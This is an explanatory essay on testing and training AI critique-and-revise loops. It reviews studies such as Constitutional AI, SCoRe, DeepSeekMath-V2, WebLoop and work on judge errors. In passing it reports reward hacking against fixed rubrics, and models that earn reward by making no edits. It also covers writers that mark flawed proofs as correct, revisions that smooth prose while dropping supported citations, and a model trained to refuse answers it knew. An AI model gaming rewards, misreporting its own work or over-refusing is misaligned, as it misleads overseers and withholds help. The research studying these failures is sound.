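The closest test with human readers comes from Microsoft. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), finance professionals chose the best of three AI answers to each question about a company and commented on it. A model then wrote two revisions of the winning answer. For one, it used the written comments. For the other, it was given only the choice of winner and had to work out improvements itself. A new group of 100 professionals rated the results for 50 questions without knowing which was which.

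| Version | Average rating out of 10 | Questions on which it rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three original answers | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised with written comments | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised without written comments | 7.29 | 10 |

Revision improved on an answer that had already beaten two others, so it seems to have added something beyond choosing the best draft. But the experts' written comments added almost nothing on average. The second version still had some help from people, because the model knew which answer they preferred and could compare it with the other two.

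The statistical tests treated the 500 ratings as independent, although they came from 100 people and covered only 50 questions. The results are therefore less certain than the published p-values suggest.

The weakest answers gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Some of this difference is probably a measurement artefact, because an answer that got a high rating by luck will tend to score lower when rated again, and a score near the top of the scale has little room to rise. To test whether revision harms good drafts, a builder should use one set of ratings to identify them and another to measure the change.

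Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested five AI research agents on revising long reports. Some revisions followed a comment about one point the report had missed. Others followed only a request to reflect on the report and revise it, which is the "revision without critique" condition. The agents carried out more than 90% of the requested additions, but they also damaged other parts of the report. Chen and colleagues measure this as:

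break rate = points covered less well after revision / points covered before revision

The break rate averaged 31% after a specific comment and 13% after the plain request. The specific comment was correct and the agent usually followed it, but for four of the five agents, overall coverage fell further with the comment than without it.

Comments that named several missing points at once worked better. The agents used older models, including a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, so current models may preserve more of the text. But a builder who checked only whether the writer had followed the comments would have judged these revisions successful.

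### Judging the prose

Readers should compare two texts written for the same task without knowing how the system produced either. The texts should have the same formatting and no traces of the process, such as a list of changes. Readers should see each pair in random order, and an AI judge should see every pair in both orders.

Length needs a separate control, because a longer report has more chances to cover what the reader wants. One of Chen and colleagues' agents covered more points than the others partly because it wrote about twice as much. The simplest control is to set the same word limit in every condition. In *CraftAlign*, rewritten stories had to stay between 85% and 115% of the original length. If the lengths still differ, the builder can check whether the result holds among pairs of outputs with similar lengths.

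Layout can also mislead readers. Ling and colleagues found that revision with comments changed the tables in more than 80% of the answers in their study. They acknowledge that showing versions side by side may draw attention to appearance and discourage close reading. A builder could ask readers what each report concludes before asking which one they prefer.

The readers should be people who would have a reason to read the report. The people who wrote the criteria are a worse choice because they are likely to look for the same qualities the reviewer asked for. In *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025), seven experts with doctoral-level training compared anonymous literature surveys.

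AI judges are cheaper than human readers but less reliable on general quality. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) describes a blind test on 30 pairs of stories, in which an AI judge agreed with people 63.3% of the time on which story followed the instructions better and 40% of the time on which was better written. The judge kept the same verdict on writing quality in 83.3% of pairs when the order changed, so a judge can be consistent and still disagree with readers.

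### How many pairs to compare

Suppose readers compare the loop's report with another condition's on 100 tasks, with one reader for each task, and prefer the loop's in 60. If the two were equally good, each choice would be like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a result at least this uneven in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.057

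C(100, 60) is the number of ways to choose 60 of the 100 tasks. Sixty wins are not quite enough to rule out chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. At 65 wins, p is about 0.004.

| Loop preferred | Two-sided p-value | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.057 | 50% to 70% |
| 65 of 100 | 0.004 | 55% to 74% |
| 120 of 200 | 0.006 | 53% to 67% |

A test can miss the threshold even if the loop improves the work. If readers would prefer the loop's reports 60% of the time in the long run, a test with 100 pairs would reach p < 0.05 a little less than half the time, and one with 200 pairs would reach it nearly 80% of the time.

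The calculation leaves out any pairs where a reader answered "no preference", but the builder should report how many there were. Ten readers on each of ten tasks don't provide 100 independent pairs, because if a report is unusually good, most of its readers would prefer it.

Comparing the loop with four conditions and the wrong-critique control takes five tests. If the tests were independent and the loop had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. A result of 65 wins passes even the strictest threshold.

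The same method works for pass-or-fail checks, such as whether every citation is genuine. A task counts as a win or loss only if one condition passes and the other fails. This is the exact McNemar test. Jiang and colleagues used it in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* to compare models that revised identical drafts.

### When readers prefer the less accurate report

Preference is a poor measure of accuracy because readers rarely open the sources. Chen and colleagues found that after a plain request to reflect and revise, Perplexity's research agent improved its presentation score on one set of questions from 89.6% to 95.6%, but the share of its cited claims that the sources supported fell from 75.3% to 7.9%. Across the tests, 68% of its reports had no citations left after such a request.

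A builder therefore needs a separate check by someone who doesn't know which condition produced the report. That person compares each claim with its source before and after revision, and counts how many faults the revision removed and how many it introduced. The total number of faults isn't enough, because removing five and adding five leaves it unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers prefer the loop's report to the first draft in 65 of 100 pairs. The fact-check finds the following:

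| | False or unsupported claims in 100 reports |
|---|---|
| In the first drafts | 300 |
| Removed by revision | 100 |
| Introduced by revision | 160 |
| In the final reports | 360 |

The number of false claims rose by 20%. If 40 reports got worse, 20 got better and 40 stayed the same, the p-value for 40 against 20 is about 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The revised reports were preferred despite being less accurate, perhaps because the loop replaced cautious statements with smoother and more confident ones.

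Averaging the two results would hide the problem. For a factual report, the builder should first require that the loop remove at least as many serious errors as it introduces, and only then consider which version readers prefer. In this example, the builder would next examine the 160 new errors. If most came from edits that changed a claim without a source, the system could block such edits. The next test would then need new tasks, because the first 100 have already influenced the design.

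## Training models on critiques and revisions

A revision loop has to run again for every task. In the sales report example, a single draft cost 12 cents and the whole loop cost 87, and the writer would begin its next report without those critiques. The alternative is to train the writer on the results so that its first drafts improve. Suppose training costs $15,000 and makes a 12-cent draft as good as the loop's best one. Each report then costs 75 cents less, and the savings cover the cost of training after 20,000 reports.

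Training on critiques and revisions changes the model's weights, so the comparison with reinforcement learning is no longer only an analogy. What the model learns persists, including any mistakes. A builder can delete a bad criterion from a reviewer's prompt in a minute, but must retrain a writer model that has learned it. Training also requires access to the weights, or to a service that can train them.

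### Constitutional AI

Anthropic trained a model on its own revisions in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that avoided harmful answers, and replaced human judgements of harm with 16 written principles. The first stage had four steps:

1. A model answers a request designed to draw out something harmful, such as help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
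2. It criticises its answer using a principle chosen at random. In this case, it objects that the answer would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. It revises the answer, then repeats the critique and revision with other principles, for four rounds in all.
4. The researchers train a second model to give the revised answers directly, with no critique in its context.

They used about 183,000 such requests and mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

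In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices trained a *preference model*, which scores new answers by how likely they are to be preferred. The score served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, though its training still relied on human judgements of helpfulness.

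Critiques added little for large models, which did about as well when they revised without one, and the critiques they wrote were often inaccurate or overstated. The harm in these answers was probably so obvious that asking the model to remove it was enough. With too much training, the model also began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

### Why sample corrections fell short

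Constitutional AI taught a model to write as if it had already revised. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues wanted a model that could correct new mistakes. The obvious method is to collect good corrections and train the model to imitate them, and they tried two versions of this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. STaR used the model's own successful corrections, while Pair-SFT paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The table compares both with their own method, SCoRe, on 500 mathematics problems.

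| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired, share of all | Spoiled, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

STaR's training examples all showed a wrong answer becoming right, so the model had no examples of keeping a right answer. After such examples were added, the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones (2.2%), but it also corrected fewer wrong answers (2.6%).

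Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained an earlier model's mistakes, and training changed which mistakes the model made. With Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the models learned to make very few edits, or none.

Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts solves the first problem but not the second. A model that answers the training problems correctly on its first try and changes nothing gets the same reward as one that corrects a mistake, so it can earn that reward without learning to revise.

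SCoRe makes revision pay. In its first stage, it rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first, so the improvement has to come from the revision. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

b = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, for example, the reward is 3 if the second answer corrects a mistake, 1 if both answers are right, and −2 if the second answer replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

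The SCoRe paper's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which is the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points on a second attempt and the untrained model's loss of 11.2. A model trained to answer only once got 61.8% right, and SCoRe's second answers improved on that by 2.6 points, or 13 problems. The evidence is stronger for code, where a second attempt raised accuracy on HumanEval from 52.4% to 64.6%. Both experiments needed answer keys or tests during training, which a report writer doesn't have.

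### Learning from words without scores

SCoRe reduces each attempt to a 1 or a 0. Luo, Liu and colleagues argue that scores discard too much information in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025). A reviewer might give the same 0.8 to an answer that is correct but repetitive and to one that is compact but full of typos.

Their method puts the critique before the task and trains the model to produce the response that received it. In the notation used earlier, training maximises the average of:

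log π_θ(y | x, c)

The model learns what sort of response earns each sort of critique, including bad ones. A user then replaces the critique with praise, such as "correct and clear", and the model writes something likely to deserve it. In theory, the result is:

π(y | x, c⁺) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × p(c⁺ | x, y)

The first factor is how likely the original model was to write y, and the second is how likely the reviewer is to give y the praise c⁺. In a second stage, the model writes with praise in its context, receives a new critique and trains on the new pair. If the reviewer criticizes the response, the model learns to associate the response with that criticism.

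The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B as the writer and GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. GRPO used the same reviewer's numerical scores.

| Training | Average of five mathematics tests | Average of three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

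Critiques therefore matched the best use of scores but didn't clearly beat it. The model did learn what the critiques meant. On one mathematics test, it got 68.5% right when given praise and 17.1% when given harsh criticism. But the training still used scores. Luo and colleagues used them to select the praise, and for the first stage they chose one right and one wrong answer to each problem.

Praise for concision made training unstable. When given this praise, the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised their brevity, and training made them shorter still. The researchers fixed the instability by removing comments about length. Praise for tone might cause a similar feedback loop in a writing system.

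### Training on drafts and revisions together

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) presents DITTO, a method that uses both verbal feedback and scores to train a model to imitate people, for instance in a negotiation. Imitating people is closer to writing than mathematics is, because there may be no single right answer.

1. The model writes a draft, y₀, and a judging model returns a score and a critique.
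2. The same model writes a revision, y₁, with the critique in its context, and the judge scores that too.
3. GRPO compares several drafts and revisions for the same task. It leaves the critique out of the context, so a good revision becomes more likely as a first draft.
4. A second update keeps the critique in the context and compares the revisions only with each other. This teaches the model to use critiques better.

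The total loss is the sum of the two:

L = L_group + L_fb

If two drafts score 4 and 5 and their revisions score 7 and 8, GRPO's relative scores in the first part are about −1.3 and −0.6 for the drafts and +0.6 and +1.3 for the revisions, so training moves the model away from the drafts and toward the revisions.

In one scenario, the model had to sell something for at least $17.30 to a buyer who couldn't pay that much. According to an early critique, the seller was dismissive and never proposed a way to reach the price. After 100 training steps, the criticism in the same scenario was that the seller's bonus schemes were too complicated.

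Across ten tasks, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.678 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.726 with DITTO, so about three quarters of the gain came without the critiques. DITTO beat GRPO on eight tasks but did worse at playing literary characters, which may be the task closest to fiction. Most of these scores are based on about 100 examples. GPT-5-nano also supplied the training feedback and judged several of the tests, so some gains may reflect its biases as a judge. The test of recognising which reply matched a person's style had fixed answers, so those biases don't explain the 14-point gain there.

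The critiques also helped the model keep its character's secrets. This ability declined during ordinary GRPO training, but DITTO preserved it better. In a critique, a reviewer can point out a leaked secret even when the combined score is high.

### A second check on the reviewer

These methods can reward a writer for satisfying a mistaken critique. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed this problem in mathematical proofs. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, they trained a reviewer, which they call a verifier, to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. A complete proof deserves 1, one with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. If s is an expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the basic reward is:

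R = 1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 earns full reward even when the fault it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgement. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier measured this improvement, so an outside expert might have found a smaller one.

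The writer then learned to produce a proof followed by a review of it. Leaving out a check on format, its reward was:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × review score

The review score is high only if the writer's verdict matches the verifier's and the writer's analysis is sound. A correct proof with an accurate review gets an overall score of 1. A fundamentally flawed proof gets up to 0.24 if the review marks it as flawed and 0 if the review marks it as correct. Before this training, the writer tended to mark its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

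As the proofs got harder, the researchers had the verifier review each one many times and had the meta-verifier vote on the faults it reported. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Training made the revision loop more effective, but the model still relied on a very large one. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and revised for up to 16 rounds.

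### How much carries over to prose

For a report, a second check can test factual objections against the sources, as described earlier, but not objections to style or argument.

*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to pick the most informative failure that can be checked in each text, and the reward depends on that check. For a report, the critic might pick the statistic most likely to be false. This takes less work than checking every sentence, but it can't reward a good argument.

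Researchers have also trained prose reviewers without a check like DeepSeek's. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for comments that are specific, actionable and focused on what matters most, but the reward doesn't test whether they are true of the story. Even so, only 2.8% of the comments received the lowest of five quality ratings in a manual evaluation. Kim and colleagues did include accuracy in TAIScore, their reward for critiques that lead to better revisions.

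The larger difficulty is deciding what good prose is. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model can recognise a compelling story more easily than it can write one, which is the advantage a reviewer needs. But training on a fixed rubric led to reward hacking, so the method adds a new criterion whenever the writer starts to overfit the old ones. A new criterion won't help if the reviewer misjudges prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf AI judges, even with generated rubrics, underrated expert human writing relative to fluent AI prose, so training on their verdicts would teach a model to write worse.

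### Training a reviewer on what happens next

Web pages offer a better test than prose because a browser can run them. *WebLoop*, a method from October 2026, trains one model to write, criticise and revise pages. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 2,880 tasks with automatic tests of whether buttons, forms and other functions worked.

For each task, the model writes three pages and the system picks the middle-scoring one among those that run but have faults. The model then writes three critiques of that page and three revisions for each critique. The reviewer sees the requirements and the code, but not the test results. Those results determine its reward, which has two parts:

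D = share of broken functions identified + share of working functions recognised − 1

H = average score of the three revisions − score of the original page

A reviewer that objects to everything gets D = 0, because it finds every broken function but recognises none of the working ones. H measures whether the critique led to repairs. For the first 15 updates the reward is D alone, and after that it is H + 0.2D. Rewarding H alone from the start gave worse results on both tests.

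| Qwen3.5-9B | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first page | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Untrained, after critique and revision | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| Trained only to write, first page | 36.9 | 23.0 |
| Trained to write and revise without critiques, after revision | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| WebLoop, first page | 39.1 | 34.2 |
| WebLoop, after critique and revision | 41.5 | 38.9 |

With this model, WebLoop's first pages scored higher than the untrained loop's revised pages, so training could replace the loop and still improve the result. This was not always true of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. On WebGen-Bench, its first pages after WebLoop training scored 32.5, below the 38.1 that its loop scored without training. The loop scored 42.8 after training.

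The value of the critiques also depended on the test. Training WebLoop on both critiques and revision, rather than revision alone, raised its final pages' scores by 1.5 points on WebRise and 12.2 on WebGen-Bench. WebRise measures quality in much the same way as the training reward, which may have left less for the critiques to add.

A builder could approximate D for reports by planting faults in good drafts. H is harder, since no browser can score a revised argument.

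### When the reviewer's errors become permanent

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a model learning a reviewer's preference. While training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI used a reward that happened to favour metaphors about creatures. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The creature metaphors then spread to responses without the personality.

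The habit also reached later models. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which it attributes to developers reusing text written by earlier models. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the developers traced the cause and removed the reward, so they had to add an instruction to its Codex prompt to suppress mentions of the creatures.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested which errors spread. In 814 training runs, small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", often with an AI judge supplying the reward. When a judge accepted a single wrong answer, the model usually memorised it for that question only. On the training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from models trained with their rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The gap was only 3 points on new questions.

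Doubts about a whole type of question spread much further. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it hadn't forgotten them. The problem wasn't visible in overall accuracy and refusal rates, which were similar to those of a model trained with an equally strict judge that didn't have this doubt.

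A panel of five judges did no better, because the judges shared the doubt. Preferences about form also passed from judge to model. Training with a judge that favoured long answers produced a model that gave long answers to new questions. This sometimes helped, for example when fuller answers corrected earlier mistakes.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, saw something similar with longer answers. They trained the same model on medical questions with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. With one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. With another, a length penalty cut the average answer's length by more than half without lowering the score. Averaging two judges' scores worked no better than using the better judge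 alone, but averaging them and also discarding answers on which they strongly disagreed worked better.

These experiments suggest which reviewer errors to worry about, although they didn't test reports. A reviewer that wrongly rejects one sales figure may do little lasting damage, but one that objects to every cautious conclusion could teach the writer to stop being cautious.

Knowledge carried over much less than taste did. Yue and Vance found that even judges who knew the right answers corrected only about one in a hundred answers on new questions. A reviewer in a loop can look up a missing figure for each new report, but a trained writer no longer has that reviewer. Training therefore seems better suited to teaching habits, such as giving a figure for every cost, while a loop with access to sources seems better suited to supplying facts.

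Before training, a builder can repeat the earlier check of counting the reviewer's objections to good drafts, but sort them by type of claim and style. If the reviewer rejects most cautious conclusions, the builder should change its instructions first. After training, the builder should compare the old and new writing models in each category, because the average can improve even when one category gets worse. Keeping the original weights lets the builder undo the training.
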